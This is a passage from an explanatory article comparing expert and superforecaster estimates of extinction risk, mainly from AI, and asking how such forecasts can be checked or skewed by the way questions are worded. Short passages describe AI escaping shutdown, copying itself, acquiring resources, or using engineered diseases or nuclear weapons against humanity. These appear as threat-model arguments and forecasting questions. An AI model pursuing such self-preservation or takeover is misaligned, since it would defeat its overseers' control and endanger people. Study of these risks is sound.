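| Non-human causes | 0.05% (5th) | 0.0043% (4th) |

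The two rows on pathogens come from a survey conducted after the tournament, because the project's funders worried that debating these questions might spread dangerous information.

The superforecasters' median extinction estimates for five separate causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median estimate of the total was 1%. Medians don't have to add up, and the organisers asked about the total separately, but the gap suggests that the superforecasters either saw considerable risk from other causes or were not very consistent about such small probabilities. Their catastrophe estimates add up to 8%, which is proportionally much closer to their total of 9%.

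### What the two groups agreed about

Experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about events with no precedent, such as global nuclear war and catastrophes caused by AI. They gave almost identical answers about asteroid impacts, whose frequency researchers can estimate from past impacts. Astral Codex Ten points out that they also largely agreed about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Before the tournament, Karger expected something like a general tendency among experts to exaggerate small probabilities or to worry more about everything, but the figures for non-human causes are evidence against this.

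The two groups were also fairly close on the speed of AI progress. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. Both groups answered before ChatGPT was released.

The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about what such systems would do to the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100. The superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%, because they expected businesses and governments to absorb new abilities gradually.

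A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Their answers show how much of the gap comes from timing.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
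| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2 |

The first row differs from the main results because it covers only people who answered the survey, including just 21 AI experts. Assuming early AGI narrows the gap between the two groups somewhat. Extending the forecast by another century narrows it more, because the superforecasters' figure triples and the experts' hardly changes. The gap also narrows over time in the main forecasts, where the experts' probability of extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100.

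More surprisingly, the groups seem to agree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median estimate for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe would be to end in extinction. For AI, this is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' figure is about 2%. The groups therefore disagree mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and less about whether it would then kill everyone else.

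Hadshar summarises the teams' arguments on both sides. Sceptics argued that killing everybody would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places, and that people would not hand critical systems to an AI they considered risky. Others replied that an AI could use many methods, from engineered diseases to nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once. They also thought people would give AI control of important systems because it would be much more efficient.

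### The spread within each group

Forecasters within each group disagreed more than the medians suggest. The ranges that Narayanan and Kapoor cite imply that a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and that a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more. Knowing only that a forecaster is an "AI expert" is therefore not enough to tell whether that person is more or less worried than a typical superforecaster.

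Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to be less worried. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 3% among all AI experts, but 0.24% among the fifth of them with the best reciprocal scores. Among the best fifth of superforecasters, it was 0.088%. If people who predict other forecasters well also tend to predict events well, this is a reason to prefer the lower figures. But the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them had discussed forecasting together for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts.

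People who gave a high estimate for one threat, such as AI, tended to give high estimates for others, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. Karger sees two explanations that the data can't distinguish. The threats may be linked, for example because AI could make biological weapons easier to build. Or people may apply a general view of how fragile the world is to every question.

A good forecasting record doesn't guarantee a low estimate. In summer 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a similarly defined global catastrophe at 30%, while the XPT's superforecasters put it at 9%. Samotsvety, whose members have a strong record, gave the much higher AI estimates quoted earlier. The superforecasters earned their record on questions that closed within about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares both groups on 38 XPT questions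 that now have answers, but those answers can't show which group is right about extinction.

### What four months of debate changed

Before the debates, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Both medians fell, and the gap narrowed because the experts' fell further.

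Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, because participants may have been responding to the news and half the experts dropped out. He described persuasion overall as "largely a wash", though he had hoped for more agreement. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the organisers say they had expected argument to change people's forecasts. They asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their answers.

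Participants had many complaints about the debates. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that 59 questions spread people's attention too thinly. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to answer more. McCluskey would have preferred to debate a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed no experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met.

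In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant described spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. They never felt any connection with their teammates because most were anonymous usernames. Another commenter wanted video calls because they had rarely seen a comment thread change anybody's mind.

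Karger agrees with much of this. He would ask fewer questions, organise the disagreements better and recruit experts more systematically. He read the discussions as they happened, and found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing". In one exchange, an expert defended a forecast by citing Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that Ord was just one philosopher with an opinion.

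Unlike Delphi studies, the debates also did not necessarily hide participants' identities after the first stage. In a passage that *Deep Analysis* quotes, the organisers say this may have been a mistake, because people find it harder to abandon a view they have defended in public.

These complaints could explain why the debates changed so little, but they explain less well why the groups disagreed at the start, when everyone answered alone.

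### A longer argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a better debate would help by organising an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptical about AI risk. The other 11 were worried experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The two groups spent eight weeks discussing one subject, in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

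Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The worried group's median started at 25% and the sceptics' at 0.1%, the figures Lohn reinterpreted. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, but many participants did not credit the debate for their changes. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three gave the growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public as their reason.

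The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap does not show how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general. The useful findings concern four possible reasons for the disagreement.

**Poor engagement.** Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

**Different expectations for the next few years.** The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. A "yes" would raise the sceptics'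 estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptics thought a "yes" had only about a 1% chance. These figures rely on people's predictions of how they will react to news, which may be poor. They also treat each question separately, although several surprises in the same direction could have a larger effect.

The organisers found substantial evidence that different expectations for the long run help explain the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such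 as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they expected more intelligent AI to be similarly dangerous to people.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about when a catastrophe might happen rather than whether one will. The worried group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was nearly 170 times the sceptics', but its median for the very bad outcomes over a thousand years was only a third higher. Those outcomes also include milder disasters, which may partly explain why the second gap is smaller.

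Superforecasters and domain experts have disagreed less in studies of how much AI raises the risk of a biological disaster. One plausible reason is that the danger is more familiar. People already know how epidemics spread and that someone could start one deliberately, and forecasters do not have to decide whether an AI would ever turn against humanity.

### What the disagreement does to a decision

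Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a programme that would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a thousandth of its size. By the superforecasters' estimate, the risk would fall from 0.38% to 0.37962%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 30,400 lives on average, at about $33,000 each. By the experts' estimate, the programme would save 240,000 lives on average, at about $4,200 each.

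| Source of the estimate | Chance of disaster by 2100 | Lives saved on average | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group, 2023 | 20% | 1,600,000 | $625 |
| XPT AI experts | 3% | 240,000 | $4,200 |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | 30,400 | $33,000 |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.12% | 9,600 | $104,000 |

The figures for the two 2023 groups treat an existential catastrophe as killing everyone, which is slightly too pessimistic.

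Whether the difference matters depends on what else the money could do. If the best alternative saves a life for $200,000, the AI programme is the better choice on all four estimates, and the official can ignore the dispute. If the alternative saves a life for $500, the AI programme is the worse choice on all four. At $20,000 per life, the official should fund the AI programme if the experts are right and the alternative if the superforecasters are right. The official has to decide whom to believe, or pay for research that might settle the dispute, only in cases like this last one.

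The assumption that $1 billion would cut the risk by a thousandth matters as much as the probabilities. An expert who thinks AI is very dangerous may also think it is very hard to make safe. If the experts believed $1 billion would cut the risk by only a ten-thousandth, their cost per life would rise to about $42,000, above the superforecasters' $33,000, and they would have the weaker case for the programme despite being more worried.

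Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) asks whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger of new biological weapons. Clancy treats the XPT as the best available source on future biological catastrophes, and the results depend heavily on whether the calculation uses the superforecasters' or the domain experts' forecasts. Karger thinks running the calculation with both sets is the right approach. If a conclusion holds with both, it is fairly secure, and if it doesn't, the analyst should admit to being uncertain.

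The gap also matters to a government that has set a limit on acceptable risk. A government that wants to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 below 5% has already succeeded if the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% is right, but has to cut the risk by more than half if the experts' estimate of 12% is right.

Deciding whether to prioritize AI or nuclear war is hard even using only the superforecasters' estimates. If a catastrophe short of extinction kills 800 million people, the smallest number that meets the XPT's definition, their median estimates imply an expected loss of about 44 million lives from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons. If it kills more than about 1.1 billion, the expected loss from nuclear weapons is larger. The experts' estimates for AI imply an expected loss of at least 312 million lives.

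The two groups disagreed much less about how to divide resources than about probabilities. Before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

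The exception makes sense if the superforecasters thought nuclear war deserved more total funding than AI but that AI had received too little so far. In that case, both groups could give the same advice to an official adding to existing budgets, but not to one building a budget from nothing.

Several sceptics in the 2023 study also objected to treating a low probability as a low priority. One regarded 1% as a high risk, and another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. The same response is reasonable when precautions are cheap relative to the danger, but the official with the $20,000 alternative would still have to choose between the experts' figure and the superforecasters'.

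## Whether long-run estimates can be checked

Even waiting until 2100 would hardly help an official choose between the experts' 6% chance of extinction by that year and the superforecasters' 1%. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to check the estimates, and if it survived, the evidence would only slightly favor the lower one. Suppose the official starts out thinking that either figure is equally likely to be the true one. Humanity has a 94% chance of surviving if the experts' figure is true and a 99% chance if the superforecasters' is, so survival to 2100 should leave the official only 51% confident in the superforecasters' figure.

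The XPT's question about catastrophe would be slightly more useful. The experts put the chance at 20% and the superforecasters at 9%, so a catastrophe would raise the official's confidence in the experts' figure from 50% to 69%. A century without one would raise the official's confidence in the superforecasters' figure from 50% to 53%.

Researchers therefore look for indirect checks. They compare forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, or score them on how well they predict one another's estimates.

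### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions (presumably counting each end date as a separate question) had answers. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened.

Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have been around the 3rd percentile in the tournament.

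Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. This is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions about extinction from their success. Someone who had predicted "no extinction" every year so far would have a perfect record, but we could learn nothing from it about the chance of extinction next year.

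Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 84th. The group median may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. A median helps because some people guess too high and others too low. It can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, as the participants did about AI.

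The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
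| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because AI improving faster than expected explains all of them. Each result alone is between two and four times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. That is a fairer measure of the combined evidence than the ratio of about 65 that would apply if the results were independent.

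The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI, which helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

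### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute then tested whether the more accurate participants gave different long-run estimates. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An official therefore can't settle the dispute about extinction by favoring the forecasters who have been more accurate so far.

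Skill at short-run questions may have no bearing on judgements about 2100, or the test may have been too weak to find a connection. Participants differed little in accuracy and answered few questions, so much of the difference in their scores was probably luck, which would hide any link with their beliefs. If the analysis covered the roughly 110 people who finished the tournament, a correlation below about 0.19 would not have been statistically significant.

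The XPT participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk, but those who were better at predicting events were no less worried than the rest. This weakens one argument for the lower estimates.

A forecaster with a good record on one subject can also do badly on another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the course of AI. Kokotajlo was mostly right about the technology, including the move from chatbots to agents, and mostly wrong about politics, geopolitics and culture. The chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity depends on governments as well as technology, so estimating it involves both the subject he forecast well and subjects he forecast badly. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, called even excellent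 forecasters an "imperfect fit" for long-term questions.

### What the 2030 questions could add

The next batch of XPT questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, an official who started out 50% confident in each estimate should become 90% confident in the experts'. If he doesn't, as both groups expect, the official's confidence in the superforecasters' estimate should rise only to 52%.

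Some questions won't show whether experts or superforecasters are more accurate. Both groups, for example, expect about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. Questions about the share of people in work in rich countries and the share of US economic output from software and information services may be more useful, because they are among the few that touch on the effects of advanced AI, which the groups disagreed about most.

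The 2030 answers will also show whether the people who were accurate over two or three years are still accurate over eight. If their advantage disappears by 2030, there is little reason to trust it for 2100. Even if it lasts, eight years is only about a tenth of the forecast period.

### Scoring forecasters by agreement with others

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-run questions, as a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In its basic form, the organisers randomly divide proven forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. A team that forecasts the chance of an engineered pandemic over the next 25 years can find out within days how close it came to the other team's figure.

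The idea is that a team cut off from its rivals has one good clue to what careful people will conclude, which is the evidence itself. Karger and colleagues analyse this as a game, in which an outcome is stable if nobody can earn more by changing only their own forecast. The outcome where everyone answers honestly and carefully is stable, but so are some bad ones, such as teams secretly agreeing on a number or everybody giving the same lazy answer because they expect the others to do so. Organisers have to design the rules so that only the honest outcome is attractive.

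Karger and colleagues propose that forecasters answer each long-run question twice, once with their own forecast and once with a prediction of another team's forecast. Forecasters get quick feedback on the second answer but wait years for feedback on the first. On short-run questions, accuracy in predicting other people's forecasts is highly correlated with accuracy in predicting events. Still, they call the method a "silver standard" and say researchers should trust it only where it reduces random variation or bias, or helps to predict things that can be checked.

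The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards a team for sharing the other team's mistakes. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thought AI had a 30% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025. If reciprocal scoring had applied to this question, a forecaster who could predict the superforecasters' estimate of 2.3% would have scored best by giving that number, although 30% was a much better forecast. The answer to that question was known three years later, but nobody will learn the right probability of extinction by 2100. A high reciprocal score therefore shows that someone understands what other forecasters think, which is worth knowing in a debate this divided, but it isn't evidence that the others are right.

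Karger and colleagues think forecasts would be worth having even if accuracy improved only for one to five years ahead, so their case does not depend on accuracy over a century. They expect the most valuable participants to be people who revise short-range forecasts as news arrives. For a slow danger, they would ask about several early warning signs, each closely linked to the danger but not to the other signs. This is a more modest use of forecasting than giving policymakers a figure for 2100.

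### What AI experts have changed their minds about

Researchers can also ask the same people again as events unfold. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 wave.

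One question asked for forecasts of METR's measure of AI ability, which is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so most of the progress the panel expected by December had come within three weeks.

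The panel's members have revised their views. The institute asked them in mid-2025 and again in 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, 2047, is now three years earlier than the experts'. In the XPT, which defined advanced AI differently, the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts'.

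But the two groups' views of the danger have not necessarily converged. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider set of predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own as a member of the panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did somewhat better, though in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution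 to one of the prize problems in September 2026. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines another survey, whose median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was 40%. The actual result was 40.7%. The survey was also close on most other benchmarks, though 20 percentage points too low on one for hacking skills. Todd adds that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment and economic growth yet.

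Given Todd's last point, superforecasters' errors about AI should have only a limited effect on anyone's view of extinction. They were wrong about the technology, but their low estimates also rested on the belief that society would absorb it slowly, which has been right so far. Their answers to the survey after the XPT give a rough idea of how much the timing matters. When they assumed AGI by 2070, their probability of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled, but it was still a sixth of the experts'.

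### AI systems that forecast

AI systems could supply forecasts in any quantity, which would help if the trouble with human forecasters is that they are too few and too slow. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the second half.

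Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but one of its objections is hard to dismiss. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, working largely alone, and the institute has compared every later AI system with that single set. The institute lists the age of those predictions among its caveats and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

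Live contests avoid that problem. Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by an average of 20 points a question. Their margin was 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives a margin of 0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 margin was statistically significant. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to competing with the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

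For extinction, it matters most where the systems' skill comes from. On ForecastBench's market questions, both people and AI systems can see a recent market price, which is itself a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with that price. It found 442 significantly less accurate than the price and, after allowing for the number of tests, none demonstrably more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the models that the institute ran without extra tools typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 71.

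There is no good market price for extinction by 2100, because anyone who bet on it and won could not collect. An AI forecaster would have to work without such a price, which seems to be the information that matters most, on a question with a far longer horizon than any it has answered. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study that points to a similar danger. Its roughly one million forecasts, from markets and other platforms, were accurate overall but systematically too high or too low in some of the most consequential areas.

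*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists other abilities that AI forecasters have not yet demonstrated. Officials mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how far the risk would fall if a government adopted a policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI, as human forecasters do. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

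AI forecasters could still help with the checkable parts of the problem. They can update forecasts on hundreds of early warning questions every day, which no panel of experts would agree to do.

### How a ranked list could be wrong

The World Economic Forum published its 2020 list of global risks on 15 January 2020, eight days before the Chinese government locked down Wuhan. Respondents had rated 30 risks the previous autumn for likelihood and impact over the next ten years. Infectious diseases came tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. A year later, with the pandemic under way, they came first for impact and fourth for likelihood. On the two-year list for 2026, they rank 27th.

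It is hard to say which position on the 2020 list was mistaken, because someone could accept everything that happened that year and still defend the whole list. The likelihood ranking implied only that at least ten other risks were more probable than infectious disease, and less probable events often happen. Weapons of mass destruction ranked second for impact, and a nuclear war would have been worse than Covid-19.

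A correct ranking can look wrong more often than it looks right. The imaginary threats P, Q and R had chances of 5%, 0.5% and 20% of striking before 2100, and would kill 1 billion, 8 billion and 10 million people. The correct order by expected deaths is P, Q, R. If the threats are independent, there is a 76% chance that none of them strikes and the list goes untested. There is a 19% chance that R strikes alone, in which case the lowest-ranked threat does all the damage. There is only a 5% chance that P is the deadliest of the three.

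A single event cannot settle whether a ranking or a probability estimate was accurate, but probabilities let us calculate how strongly the event favours one forecaster over another. Suppose that in 2019 one forecaster had given a 2% chance, and another 20%, to a pandemic that would kill at least 10 million people within ten years. Covid-19 would then favour the second forecaster by ten to one. If the first had instead ranked pandemics tenth and the second had ranked them first, Covid-19 would still favour the second, but nobody could say by how much.

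In the XPT, superforecasters and experts both ranked QuALITY as the most likely of four AI outcomes and the Olympiad as the least likely, and they differed only on the order of MATH and MMLU. Since all four outcomes occurred, neither ranking was better than the other. Only the probabilities show that the experts had thought the outcomes more likely than the superforecasters did.

The simplest way to score a ranking of events that happen fairly often is to pair each risk that struck with each one that didn't, and count how often the risk that struck had the higher rank. Suppose 3 of 30 risks strike within ten years, and they had ranked 1st, 4th and 15th. The list has 67 of the 81 pairs in the right order, or 83%, where a random list would average 50%. The compilers would have to define each risk clearly enough for people to agree on whether it had struck, which the World Economic Forum's broad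 categories make difficult. The method also can't score a ranking of extinction threats, because none of them has struck.

Reciprocal scoring could be adapted to rankings by asking each team to predict the order the other will choose. The same weakness would remain, since two teams that both ranked pandemics too low would each earn a high score.

Researchers who have data on frequency can challenge a rank without waiting for a disaster. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his list but included asteroids, although the frequencies that Willis and colleagues later gave make a supervolcanic eruption far more likely than a large impact. Bostrom could reply that hardly any eruption would kill everyone. The argument would then depend on the probability of extinction after an eruption, and there is no record from which to estimate it.

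## How the way of asking changes the answer

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction against a record, so the wording of the question can greatly affect the answer. When the XPT's organisers asked members of the public about extinction in two formats, the two sets of answers differed by a factor of more than half a million.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams. They first asked for percentages, and the graduates' median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the tournament experts' 6% and 3%.

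They then surveyed the same sample in a different format, which began with ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| | Percentage format | 1-in-X format with examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
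| Extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| AI's share of the total | 40% | 50% | |

The first set of answers implies an expected loss of 400 million lives from extinction, and the second implies a loss of about 530. The $1 billion programme that cuts the risk from AI by a thousandth would cost about $6,000 per life saved using the first set and almost $4 billion using the second.

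In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the difference between the percentage and "1 in X" answers to anchoring, the tendency of people's guesses to stay near a number they have just seen or thought of. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. Anchoring could affect answers in both formats. People associate "1 in X" with very rare events, such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning, whereas the percentages they meet in everyday life are nearly always above 1%. To give 1 in 15 million as a percentage, they would have to write 0.0000067%. Titotal points out that at least one set of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and both may be.

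People who try to be modest about what they know can also give higher percentages. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked for the chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. Anyone who avoids high confidence in this way will overestimate the chance of every rare event they know little about.

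The second survey changed both the answer format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more. Both medians were slightly beyond the odds for the newborn president, which suggests that some respondents chose their answers by comparison with the examples. The organisers could separate the two effects by showing one group the lightning figure as 0.0003% and asking for percentages, and asking another group for "1 in X" without examples.

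### Whether experts are as easily influenced

The organisers did not try the second format on the tournament's experts or superforecasters. The question was still open in October 2025, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues discussed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* whether AI researchers would show the same effect. They thought it possible, although the researchers' knowledge of AI and quantitative training might protect them. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If inexperience with improbable events explained the high answers, one would expect the opposite. But people who were already worried may have spent more time thinking about the risks.

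There is some evidence that the percentage format constrained superforecasters less than the public. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so many of them were willing to write very small percentages.

Even if the second format moved the AI experts only a sixth as many orders of magnitude as it moved the graduates, their median for extinction from AI would fall by a factor of about nine, from 3% to 0.33%, which is below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Changing the question format could therefore remove the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters, which four months of debate barely changed.

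*Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* discusses a plan by the Forecasting Research Institute to measure how reliably forecasters handle small probabilities and to find better ways of asking for them. One idea is comparative judgement, or asking people how likely one event is relative to another, which would be close to asking for a ranking.

### Whether the order survives

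The graduates' estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, but AI's share of the total rose only from 40% to 50%. These shares are rough, because the medians for separate risks need not add up to the median for the total. AI's share could not sensibly exceed 100%, because extinction by AI is one kind of extinction, but it could have fallen to 1%.

If the way of asking affects the relative sizes of the risk estimates less than their absolute values, an official with a fixed budget for preventing extinction can still use the answers to divide it. The absolute values matter when the official has to decide how large that budget should be, or whether the money would save more lives in road safety.

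The proportions may hold only for threats that people estimate in the same way. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1 million for asteroids and comets is based on counts of real objects, so the format of a questionnaire affects it less. Compared with that estimate, the graduates' first answer puts the risk from AI at 20,000 times the risk from an impact, and their second puts it at a thirtieth. The format can therefore reverse the order of a list that includes both natural hazards and threats such as AI, as most lists of catastrophes do.

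The two surveys also provide little evidence about how people would order several threats. In the percentage format, the graduates' median estimate for extinction by nuclear war was 2%, the same as for AI. Many people probably answered in whole percentages, so a finer scale might have put either threat first. A proper test would ask people about half a dozen threats in both formats and compare the two rankings.

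### How wording moved AI researchers' answers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Grace and colleagues report the October 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. The team often gave different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents, so any large difference between the answers should come from the questions, not from who answered them.

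The largest difference was in forecasts of when AI would surpass people. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would be feasible. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

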